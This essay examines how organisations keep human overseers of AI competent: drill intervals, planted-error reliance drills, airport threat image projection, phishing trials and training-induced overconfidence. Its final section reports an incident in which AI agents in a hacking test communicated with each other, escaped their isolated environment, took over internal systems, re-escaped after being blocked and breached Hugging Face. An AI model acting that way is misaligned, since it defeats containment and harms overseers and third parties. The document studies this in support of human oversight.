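Suppose staff need 1 unit of skill to work safely without the checker, they lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and training that begins when the checker fails takes four periods to have any effect. If they have exactly 1 unit when it fails, they have enough skill for the first period but fall short for the next three, with 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 units, before the training starts to help.

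To have 1 unit left in the fourth period, they must start with an amount that is still 1 after shrinking by 10 percent three times:

- starting skill × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1
- starting skill = 1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

They therefore need about 37 percent more skill on the first day than the job requires. If training didn't take effect for eight periods, they would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1 units. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a promise to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect anyone until the retraining takes effect.

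The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already due to arrive, if working by hand during the failure maintains the skill, or if the failure is short. No reserve is needed if the work can wait, as it often can on a distillation column. Staff can also compensate by stopping more readily. In the model, accepting false alarms on 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent raises detection at the first failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the best checker.

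The same arithmetic gives an interval between drills. Suppose a period is a month and each drill brings the column operator up to 2 units, with no other practice in between. The AI could fail on the day before her next drill, so she must never drop below 1.372 units. She has 1.46 units left after three months and 1.31 after four, so she needs a drill every three months.

If she lost only 5 percent a month, she would need a smaller reserve of about 1.17 units and could go ten months between drills. Halving the rate of forgetting more than triples the interval, so a guess at the rate isn't good enough. A loss of 10 percent a month is plausible, since it would halve a skill in about six and a half months, which is close to the accuracy figure in *Procedural skill retention and decay*. But that analysis measures skill differently, and it averages over tasks that may have little in common with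 supervising an AI.

An organisation would do better to measure the loss of skill in its own staff, though this takes more testing than one might expect. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the skill one person loses in one period. To detect a loss, the organisation would have to leave longer gaps between tests or pool results from many people.

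Until someone has done this for AI operators, it seems reasonable to start with practice every three months or so at diagnosing faults and running the process without the AI. A well-learned manual routine can probably go longer without practice. An operator who has never run the column by hand needs full training first.

### Rules that set an interval

Aviation and nuclear regulators already set intervals for practice. Under the US rules that Gan and Gan summarise (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59), a reactor operator keeps active status by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before returning. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

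14 CFR 121.439 requires US airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues flew for a European airline and made 3.4 landings a month. They would have made about ten in 90 days, more than three times the US minimum, yet a quarter of them still strayed outside the licence limits. Landings also don't give pilots practice at diagnosing a false altimeter reading.

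Rules for flying without passengers come closer to matching the practice interval to the skill. According to Casner and colleagues, the rules let a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which is more cognitively demanding.

Making sure that people practise the right thing is harder. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their training and everyday flights, because constantly using the autopilot doesn't maintain the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying and was poorly placed to find out how often they did it.

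The reactor rules are the better model for AI, because they combine a minimum amount of practice with an annual test and a supervised return to duty for people who fall behind. But they need adapting to count only hours when the AI was off. A reactor operator practises much of her job by running the plant, even on a quiet shift, whereas an operator who spends seven shifts watching an AI run a column has practised only watching.

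The EU AI Act sets no interval for override practice. Articles 14 and 26 call for competent, trained overseers, but do not specify how they should stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

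It makes sense that the Act doesn't set a practice interval, because one interval could hardly suit both a hiring tool and an AI inside a medical device. But it could have required each organisation to choose an interval and justify it with test results. Because Article 26 requires competence as well as training, a regulator could argue that overseers who trained once and then let their skills fade no longer meet the requirement.

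## Can tests be hidden in everyday work?

Operators expect trouble in a simulator, so a manager who wants to know how an operator behaves on an ordinary day has to test her during ordinary work. One way is to occasionally plant an error in the AI's output, without telling her which output contains it, and record whether she catches it. The planted errors would also ensure that she always has something to find.

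Hidden tests suit AI whose output a person approves before it takes effect, such as a draft email, a diagnosis or a proposed valve setting. Planting a fault in a controller that moves a distillation column's valves itself would disturb a column full of chemicals, so hidden tests are unsuitable there.

### Five steps and a doctor's inbox

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose such a test for people who take advice from AI. In their main example, doctors use a language model to draft replies to patients' emails and may be too busy to read every draft closely. The drill has five steps:

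1. Choose the impairment. Doctors rarely give patients wrong information, and accuracy matters more here than speed, so a small error that could harm a patient is enough. Where speed matters more, managers have to judge how bad a quick answer must be before a slower human one is better. If they can't, they can plant errors of different sizes and see which ones people miss.
2. Assess the risk. Most of these emails are not urgent, and the email system can block outgoing messages during the drill. Doctors can suspend drills if a patient needs an immediate answer.
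3. Run the drill. In about one email in a thousand, the model follows an instruction to include some false medical information. The system flags any doctor who tries to send it.
4. Check for harm. Investigators correct any damage, watch for anxiety among staff and explain the drill to the doctor, so that she doesn't start rejecting good drafts as well.
5. Correct over-reliance. A doctor who missed the error hears about it at once. People who keep missing errors take a course. If many doctors miss them, the organisation changes how it uses the AI or, at the extreme, removes it.

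Hunter and colleagues propose this method but did not test it. They outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer exam questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help that included one or two planted errors followed by feedback.

The drill also doesn't quite measure over-reliance as they define it. They call a user over-reliant if she follows AI advice on a problem she would have solved better on her own. In a demonstration, they instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead, and it attributed an unusual heart sound to a narrowed valve when the right answer was a hole between two chambers of the heart. A student who accepts this may trust the model too much and need to check its answers more, or she may never have learned what the sound means and need to study cardiology. Investigators would have to test her on similar questions without the AI to find out which.

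A planted error that gets through could hurt someone. Blocking outgoing mail removes most of this danger, but a doctor who believes the false draft might repeat it to a patient on the phone, so she needs to learn within minutes that it is false. In some settings no safeguard is good enough. Hunter and colleagues say that nobody should plant errors in a live system for nuclear command and control, where misleading the user is extremely dangerous. Drills for those operators belong in a separate training environment, even though they are less realistic there.

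### Ten planted errors per thousand

Suppose an AI makes 1 real error in every 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants 10 more. The share of faulty outputs rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, but 10 of the 11 faults are now planted.

People become reluctant to report what they rarely see, so more frequent faults should make the operator more willing to report one. The table applies the earlier signal detection model to an operator with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who only wants to be right as often as possible. It assumes she can't tell planted errors from real ones.

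| Planted per 1,000 outputs | Share of outputs that are faulty | Share of faults that are planted | Share of faults she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 91% | 11% |
| 29 | 3.0% | 97% | 23% |

Planting one test case per thousand, the rate in the email example, makes almost no difference to how many faults this operator misses. Even at ten per thousand, the operator misses about nine faults in ten. A reliance drill at the lower rate can test doctors, but it can't do much to keep them alert between tests.

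Planted faults may help more by giving the operator a stronger reason to care about missing one. The organisation knows about every planted fault she misses, while a real one may never come to light. With ten planted faults per thousand items, she will catch 84 percent of faults if she minds missing one about 90 times as much as raising a false alarm. Without them, she would have to mind a miss about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm to catch the same share.

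Planted errors also help managers estimate how many real errors staff missed. If staff catch 80 percent of the planted errors and 8 real ones, there were probably about 10 real errors, 2 of which they missed. The estimate is only reliable if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Planted errors may well be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 outputs containing 1,000 planted errors and 100 real ones. Because 91 percent of the errors are planted, the quickest way for her to get a good score is to learn what planted errors look like. If they have some giveaway, she might catch 950 of them but only 30 of the real errors. Her manager would see a score of 95 percent and have no way of knowing that she had missed most of the real errors.

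The instruction in the GPT-4o mini demonstration would create a giveaway of this kind. It called for a false answer "with a very short explanation". If the model's usual answers run to several paragraphs, users will soon learn to suspect short ones. The instruction also called for the answer to be as convincing as possible, but real errors may not be convincing. Real errors that colleagues caught earlier, with the details changed, might make better planted errors.

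An operator who can't tell planted errors from real ones may still learn a bad habit. If ten of every eleven errors she reports bring up a message saying the error was only a test, she may report the real one and wait for the same message.

The planted errors could also make the operator trust the AI too little, as Bainbridge warned about deliberate failures, because the AI appears to make eleven times as many errors as it really does. Telling her about each planted error right after she catches or misses it should correct that impression. She will then know that real errors are rare, but she will still have to check for them as long as she can't tell in advance which errors are planted.

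The number of planted errors also affects the danger to others. Suppose that planting errors raises the share of real errors an operator catches from 50 to 70 percent. If every 1,000 outputs contain 1 real error and 10 planted ones, she stops an extra 0.2 real errors but misses 30 percent of the planted ones, so 3 get past her. If more than one in fifteen of those also gets past the safeguards behind her, and planted errors are as harmful as real ones, the drill does more damage than it prevents.

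### Imaginary bombs in real suitcases

Laboratory researchers have long added artificial signals to vigilance tasks. In one two-hour monitoring task with 82 university students, real signals had a probability of 2 percent and artificial ones 8 percent. Students detected more of the real signals when the artificial ones looked identical to them. The researchers concluded that artificial signals can improve detection if they closely resemble real ones, and that immediate feedback can also help.

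In another laboratory experiment, making signals more frequent partway through a session made people more willing to report them and reduced the decline in detection. Changing the frequency from one session to the next had no significant effect. An organisation might therefore do better to spread its planted tests through every shift than to save them for test days.

Airports hide tests in everyday baggage screening on a large scale. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the scans of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, she has to check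 the scan again without it, in case the bag contains a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

The design avoids most of the harm that a planted error could do. The bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets nothing dangerous onto the plane. She also gets feedback on spotting bombs throughout her career, even though real ones are so rare that she may never see one.

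Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the projections were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study by other researchers had found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another, so this is useful evidence that screeners do not catch projections just by learning to recognise the fakes.

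All the screeners saw planted images, so there was no comparison group to show whether the images made them better. This form of the technique also records only which planted images a screener catches or misses. She can raise her score by stopping more bags of every kind, and the score does not count the passengers she delays unnecessarily.

Screeners have reported that they sometimes spot a projection because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how such flaws affect detection by having 83 professional screeners search images that included projections from a real airport. About one projection in six had a visible flaw. In some of these, the bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners found it more easily. In others, the bomb seemed to pass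 through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, but this had no clear effect on detection.

The overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of projections instead of 11.7 percent. In their earlier work, flaws appeared in about 45 percent of projections onto loose items in a tray but only about 7 percent of projections onto bags. They recommend projecting onto moderately full bags, which hide the flaws better.

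Keeping hidden tests believable takes continual work. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. A hospital would need something similar for its planted medical errors. Bombs look much the same from year to year, but the hospital would probably have to revise its errors whenever a new model began making different mistakes.

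### Two large trials of fake phishing emails

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills with phishing simulations, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. They suggest companies could sell reliance drills in much the same way. Of all hidden workplace tests, phishing simulations have had the largest randomised trials, and the results are discouraging.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied employees of a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied the staff of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. In both trials, everyone received fake phishing emails. When employees fell for one, a randomly chosen group saw a web page with a lesson about phishing, while the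 others got no lesson.

| | Logistics and finance company | Medical centre |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake emails sent to each person | 8 | 8 |
| Clicks in the groups assigned to lessons | 16 percent more (3,593 against 3,087) | 1.7 percentage points fewer, on average |

At the company, the difference was larger for more dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment. Employees in the lesson groups took such actions 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for other employees. Lain and colleagues suggest that the lessons may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

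At the medical centre, the lessons helped, but the wording of the fake email mattered far more. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the eighth, so passing even several tests did not mean that someone would pass the next one.

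Ho and colleagues found two likely reasons why the lessons did so little. Only people who clicked got a lesson, and in a typical month they made up about a tenth of the staff. Most of them ignored it. More than half of the visits to the lesson page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the lessons.

People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than people who received one and didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although people who finished a lesson without interactive exercises did no better afterwards. Ho and colleagues also cite a smaller experiment by Lain's team in which lessons worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing again. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reminding people of the danger.

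In the two large trials, both groups received the fake emails, so the trials tested only the effect of the lesson. The fake emails may have made everybody more careful, but finding out would require a group that received none until a final test. The trials do show that an organisation can test its staff for many months, teach the ones who fail, and still have a large share of them fail the next convincing test.

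Lain and colleagues also found that warning employees about a fake email as they read it worked much better than giving them a lesson after a mistake. A random two-thirds of the employees saw a warning above each fake email that it looked suspicious. The third without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the third with a short warning and 1,289 for the third with a more detailed one.

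For AI oversight, this suggests marking doubtful outputs as well as testing whether people notice them. But the company knew which emails were fake, so it could put a warning on every one. A system that flags an AI's errors will miss some, and automation bias could lead people to accept whatever it hasn't flagged.

### What should the staff know?

Neither employer asked its staff for consent to the individual tests or debriefed everyone afterwards. Employees at both knew that fake phishing emails might come, but not when. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can waste people's time and make them distrust their employer. The company cancelled their planned ninth email, which imitated a fraudulent message from the chief executive, because it caused so much confusion.

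Staff may welcome or resent being tested. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees welcomed phishing simulations as a chance to learn and to check their knowledge, but also research that found more stress, fatigue from too many warnings, and lower confidence. Hunter and colleagues point out that a doctor who feels her employer is trying to trick her may turn to an AI tool that the employer can't monitor. The employer then couldn't test how she uses that tool.

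An employer can avoid much of the deception by keeping secret only which outputs contain planted errors. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that projected images were used to monitor their performance, and their scores still predicted how well they found real items. So a hospital could tell its doctors that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. It could also let them help write the rules before it plants any errors.

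Reliance drills have an advantage over phishing simulations. A convincing phishing email often has to exploit something its readers care about, and employees may reasonably object to a false announcement about their vacation. A wrong dose in a draft reply to a patient doesn't exploit the doctor's hopes or fears, but the patient hasn't agreed to wait longer for an answer because of a drill.

How the scores are used also matters. UC San Diego Health told employees that failing a simulation would not affect their jobs. The European Union requires extra training for baggage screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Penalties encourage people to look for errors, but also to study the signs that reveal a plant and warn each other about the latest one. Extra practice seems a better response to a missed plant than punishment, particularly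 because even careful people will miss some, and a few plants a year are too few to distinguish them from careless people.

### How far does this apply to checking an AI?

The phishing trials are a warning about rare tests followed by a short lesson, but they are much weaker evidence about frequent tests. Each employee got eight fake emails over eight or fifteen months, mixed in with all their ordinary work messages. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 29 of every 1,000 bags contained a projection. A reliance drill with one planted test per 1,000 emails would be much closer in frequency to the phishing trials than to the airport.

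The people being tested also differ. A baggage screener at the screen does little except look for threats. Most employees read email to get something else done, and thinking about security distracts them from it. Someone employed to review an AI's decisions has a job like the screener's, which makes the airport results more encouraging for her. The doctor with a full inbox is in much the same position as the employees in the phishing trials, although she at least knows she is supposed to check each draft.

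Feedback could also work better than it did in the phishing tests. There, employees were able to close the lesson page as soon as it opened, and those who avoided the fake email learned nothing from it. A system for approving AI drafts could show the doctor the planted error before she moves on, whether or not she caught it. That would be more like the Berlin training, which made students check more. But the training's protection was specific to the kind of error they had practiced on, so planted errors in doses may not teach a doctor to notice a missing allergy warning.

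Being careful takes more work when people are checking AI output. An employee who ignores a suspicious email usually loses little, even if it was genuine, but a doctor who rejects a correct AI-drafted reply has to write one herself.

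## Can drills make operators or their organisations overconfident?

Override drills could backfire, as the phishing lessons did at the logistics company. An operator who has smoothly taken over a simulated distillation column may overrate her skill at running the real one. She may mistake a real alarm for another exercise, and her managers may treat a passed drill as proof that the plant is safe.

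There is hardly any direct evidence on whether drills make operators or their organisations overconfident. Nobody seems to have compared complacency between AI operators who do override drills and those who don't. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with failures makes people check more, but they lasted hours and did not test a drill programme that runs for years. The best evidence that practice can make people overconfident comes from training drivers to handle icy roads.

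### Learning to skid

In 1979, Norway introduced courses in slippery-road driving and night driving, and divided driver training into two phases. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured how the courses affected accidents. Neither course had any effect when drivers took it in basic training. In the second phase, the night-driving course reduced accident risk for a couple of years, but the slippery-road course increased it. Both effects appeared only among men.

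*Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008), a Norwegian evaluation of a later skid course, summarises Glad's explanation that the slippery-road course concentrated on handling the car, so men may have finished it overconfident in their skill and not wary enough of ice, and then driven less carefully. Accident figures alone can't confirm this, because they don't measure what the men believed.

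Professional drivers may also be affected. Christensen and Glad (1996) used three methods to study a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles. All three pointed to more accidents among drivers who had taken the course, although only one of the increases was statistically significant. Christensen and Glad were unsure whether the course raised accident risk, but were confident that it didn't lower it.

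Gregersen (1996) tested the link between training and confidence more directly by randomly assigning 53 learner drivers to two kinds of 30-minute skid training. Both groups drove on a practice area in Stockholm, with equipment that made the car slide as if on ice. Instructors taught the "skill" group exactly how to use the pedals, and tried to make them as good as possible at braking and swerving in an emergency. The "insight" group got only a brief explanation of the theory and made their own decisions at the wheel. Their training emphasised that a skid is unpredictable and that their ability to control one might be limited.

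A week later, the skill-trained and insight-trained drivers handled the car about equally well, but the skill group rated their ability higher and were more likely to overestimate it. The experiment had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether skill training raised confidence, insight training lowered it, or both. It also didn't include data on the drivers' later crashes on real roads.

From 1990, Finland required all learner drivers to take skid training that emphasised awareness of risk, including avoiding slippery roads altogether. Katila and colleagues (2004) sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of them licensed the year before the change and half the year after, and about three quarters replied. The course had no detectable effect on slippery-road accidents. In a smaller survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident and less afraid of slippery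 roads, although its designers had tried to avoid this.

*The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021), a review for New Zealand's transport agency, concludes from the Finnish results that the relationship between confidence and safety is complex. Katila and colleagues argued that confidence need not be dangerous, because safety depends on how drivers use their skills. A more confident driver might stay calm in a skid, or might drive faster because she expects to recover from one.

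The exercises may explain why the Finnish course raised confidence anyway. In a survey of skid courses in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, instructors considered anticipating danger more important than manoeuvring the car, but their students thought the courses gave both equal importance. The courses relied heavily on manoeuvring exercises, and students apparently judged what mattered by how they spent their time. In an override drill, an operator who hears a five-minute talk about spotting a bad controller and then adjusts valves for an hour may likewise conclude that the valves are the hard part.

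Sweden changed its skid-training syllabus in 1999 to teach awareness of risk instead of how to handle critical situations, according to *Evaluation of New Course Syllabus for Skid Training*. But overconfidence is hard to reduce. The course that Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg evaluated tried to give risk-seeking students a more realistic view of their abilities and cautious students more confidence. In one braking demonstration, instructors typically put the risk-seekers in the car meant to fail and the cautious students in the one meant to succeed.

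Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg compared 98 students on this course with 71 on the ordinary one and found no clear difference in accidents or confidence. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Interviews from another evaluation suggest that the risk-seekers felt singled out and distrusted their instructors. An overconfident operator would probably react similarly if plant managers staged a failure to humble them.

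### A good afternoon in the simulator

Even an honest and careful operator can misjudge what she has learned. Suppose she practises taking over the column five times in one afternoon. She needs 15 minutes to steady the level on the first attempt and 5 on the fifth. She may naturally conclude that she can now do it in 5 minutes.

But the 5 minutes measure her performance that afternoon. Learning is the lasting change that would still help her months later or with a different fault. In *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on physical and verbal skills, Soderstrom and Bjork explain that people can improve during practice without learning much that lasts, and can also learn when no improvement is visible. Some changes to training even make performance better and learning worse, or the reverse.

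Bjork (1999) warned that learners can therefore be fooled by their own performance. By the fifth attempt, our operator can repeat the valve settings that worked on the fourth, much as the Delft pilots with predictable practice could repeat their last flight. Her instructor sees the same improvement, so he may be fooled too.

Short courses are especially likely to make people overconfident. In *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, the Dutch road safety institute SWOV says that skid courses are too short to make the necessary actions automatic, and that some of these actions are counterintuitive. Drivers still think they have mastered them. An operator who runs the column by hand one morning a year may overestimate their skill in the same way.

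An operator who is overconfident about the last step of an override may start the override too late. Suppose the level is rising and will trip the plant in 20 minutes if it keeps rising. The operator would rather not switch off the AI if it is about to recover. If her drill led her to believe she can steady the column in 5 minutes, she may watch for another 15 before taking over. But if she has lost some of her skill since the drill and now needs 12 minutes, she has to take over within 8, so waiting 15 would be 7 minutes too long.

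An instructor can easily check whether an operator is overconfident. After a drill, he can ask her to predict how long the same task would take her in three months, then test her at that point without a warm-up and show her both times. If she predicted 5 minutes and took 12, she learns that she overestimated herself, and nobody has to embarrass her with a staged failure.

### "Real-world or exercise?"

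On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston called a US air defence centre to report a hijacked plane. A large military exercise was scheduled for that day, and the person who answered asked whether the hijacking was "real-world or exercise". *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) considered whether the exercise had slowed the military's response. The commander of North American air defence told the commission that adjusting to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff were on duty.

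One case can't settle the matter, but it includes both effects a drill might have. People may lose time wondering whether an event is real, and may gain time because they are already prepared.

The worry that drills dull people's responses is based on research on false alarms. In the "cry wolf" effect, people who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly to a true one or ignore it. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, so they ignored most alarms when only a quarter were true.

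False alarms don't always have this effect at work. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them later. They often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers can see on their radar screens whether a conflict is developing, whereas the laboratory participants had no comparable way to check. Operators with good instruments may likewise be able to check an alarm instead of judging it only by how often earlier ones were false.

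If drills worked like false alarms, they could make operators much less likely to respond. Suppose the column's AI fails once in five years and the plant runs four unannounced drills a year. Over those five years, 20 of the 21 events will be drills. An operator whose response rate matched the share of events that were real would ignore nearly all of them.

However, an operator learns from a false alarm that responding was a waste of effort, whereas a drill requires her to respond. If she has to carry out the full override in both drills and real events, knowing that an event is probably a drill doesn't change what she does. She has a reason to ignore it only if nobody minds when she skips a drill.

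An operator may also learn a shortened response. In many exercises, people say what they would do instead of doing it, or stop once they have named the right procedure. An operator who has always ended a drill by announcing that she would switch to manual may hesitate at that point when the failure is real. Direct evidence that drills slow responses in this way is hard to find. Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same number of drills, stopping one group before the override and letting the other complete it, and then comparing how they respond to a fault they believe is real.

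### When a passed drill becomes a licence

Driver training also suggests that an institution may cancel the benefit of a course by rewarding people for taking it. New Zealand lets drivers under 25 who complete an approved course apply for a full licence after 12 months on a restricted one instead of 18. In an evaluation that Beanland and Huemmer cite, trained and untrained drivers had similar crash rates overall, but trained drivers who didn't apply early crashed significantly less. Perhaps the course made people safer, but getting a full licence earlier offset the benefit. The drivers who didn't apply early may also have been more careful to begin with.

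A trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, raises the same possibility with a stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned over 16,000 high school students to a 70-hour driving course, a 21-hour course or no course. The first analysis found fewer crashes among the trained students in their first six months of driving. A reanalysis that adjusted for differences in licensing and amount of driving found more crashes among students assigned to the longer course than among those assigned to no course. Training also led more students to get licences, and to get them earlier, which may have offset any benefit from the courses.

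With an AI, the equivalent would be a manager who sees a crew pass an override drill and decides that one operator can supervise two columns, or that the AI can run closer to the pressure limit. The plant may then be more dangerous even if the crew is better prepared. An evaluation that tested only the crew would not measure this added danger.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued in 2022 that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight required. He concluded that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

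Suppose a benefits agency buys an algorithm that sometimes stops payments to people who are entitled to them. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every decision. If the caseworker can't tell the wrong decisions from the right ones, her review doesn't protect claimants, but it still makes the algorithm easier to defend. A drill could make this worse by letting the agency add that its caseworkers are trained.

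Whether Green's charge holds depends on what caseworkers can actually do, and a drill can test that. The agency could put 20 wrongly stopped payments among the files in a training session and count how many the caseworkers restore. If they restore 4, the agency has evidence that its safeguard works poorly. A written policy can't provide such evidence, because it only states what caseworkers are supposed to do. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a drill that people can fail is one way to get that evidence.

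This reply works only if failing the drill has consequences. If the agency repeats the session until everyone passes, or keeps using the algorithm in the same way after a bad result, Green's criticism applies to the drill too. The agency also has to report the failures, because critics who hear only about the passes can't tell whether the caseworkers are competent or the test is easy.

Even an honest run of passes proves less than managers might think. A crew that would fail 45 percent of drills still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing five in a row. In general, after n passes and no failures, the highest failure rate that we can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is:

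- 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45 percent after 5 passes and 14 percent after 20. It takes 59 passes in a row to bring it down to 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the drills are as hard as real failures and that the results are independent of each other, and both assumptions make the crew look better than it is. A single failed drill can be much more informative than a pass, because it shows that the crew can't always cope.

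Even the best drill leaves some of Green's criticism unanswered. Caseworkers who restore 18 of 20 wrongly stopped payments have shown that they can catch errors, but not that the agency should be using the algorithm. The algorithm's rules may be unfair even when it applies them correctly. Passing one kind of drill also doesn't show that staff can handle the other parts of an override. Staff who could manage 72 hours without AI might still not notice when to switch it off.

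### Overriding when the AI was right

Drills can also make people intervene too much. An operator who has just practised with a series of failures may mistake an odd reading for another. If she also overrates her manual skill, she will see even less reason to leave the AI alone.

Suppose that 1,000 times over several years, the column behaves oddly enough to make the operator consider taking over from the AI. The AI is failing in 10 of these cases and handling the other 990 properly. The table compares two invented training programmes that help her catch the same number of failures.

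| | Failures caught, of 10 | Needless overrides, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| After training that made her more suspicious | 8 | 99 |
| After training that made her better at telling failures from normal operation | 8 | 20 |

Both programmes catch 3 more failures. The one that makes the operator more suspicious also adds 89 needless overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does more than about 30 times as much harm as a needless override (89 ÷ 3). The one that improves her judgment adds only 10, so it is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about 3.3 times as much harm (10 ÷ 3).

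If a needless override wastes $20,000 of product and a missed failure costs $400,000, the extra suspicion saves $1.2 million but wastes $1.78 million, so the plant would have been better off without the training. If a missed failure costs $2 million, the same training saves $6 million and is well worth the waste. So a plant where failures injure people should tolerate many more needless overrides than one where failures only spoil a batch.

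The balance also shifts as the AI improves. If only 1 of the 1,000 odd episodes were a real failure, the extra suspicion would lead operators to catch 0.3 more failures on average and make about 90 more needless overrides. That extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed failure did about 300 times as much harm as a needless override. Training that made sense for an unreliable controller can therefore stop being worthwhile when a more reliable one replaces it, even if the operators behave as before.

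Taking over can cause an accident as well as lost product. An operator who is out of practice could upset a column that the AI was running well. If more than about one in 30 needless takeovers ended in an accident as bad as a missed failure, the more suspicious operator would cause more accidents than she prevented. Similarly, a doctor could replace a correct AI diagnosis with her own wrong one.

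Most drills give operators no practice at avoiding needless overrides. If every session contains a failure, taking over is always right, and an operator who does so at the first odd reading will score highly. Some sessions should therefore include a swinging level that the AI is handling correctly, for example during heavy rain. The instructor can then see whether the operator checks the weather and the valves before taking over, and how much product would have been lost by doing so.

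## Can people rehearse stopping an AI agent that works faster than they do?

An operator who sees the level swing in a distillation column usually has a few minutes to check the weather and the valves before she takes over. Someone supervising an AI agent may have much less time. In a hypothetical case where an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor needs ten minutes to investigate an alert, the agent takes 300 more actions before she decides what to do. A hundred agents working together would take 30,000. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in four other countries warn that trouble is harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

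Agents also leave more behind than a valve controller does. When the operator switches the controller off, the valves stay where they are. An agent may have handed part of its task to other agents that carry on after it stops, scheduled an email for the next morning, or created an account that still works.

People can't always take over an agent's work by hand. When they can't, the fifth step of an override, continuing safely without the system, may mean leaving the work undone or doing a small part of it slowly.

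People can't expect to catch each bad action, but they can stop the whole run. Two organisations had to do this outside a drill in July 2026.

### The alert of 27 June

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The company's technical report, published that August, gives the following sequence of events.

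| Date | What the agents did | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet | An internal team observed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | After an automatic alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded an internal software store that they had taken over | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
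| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a different route | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Had not yet detected the break-in |
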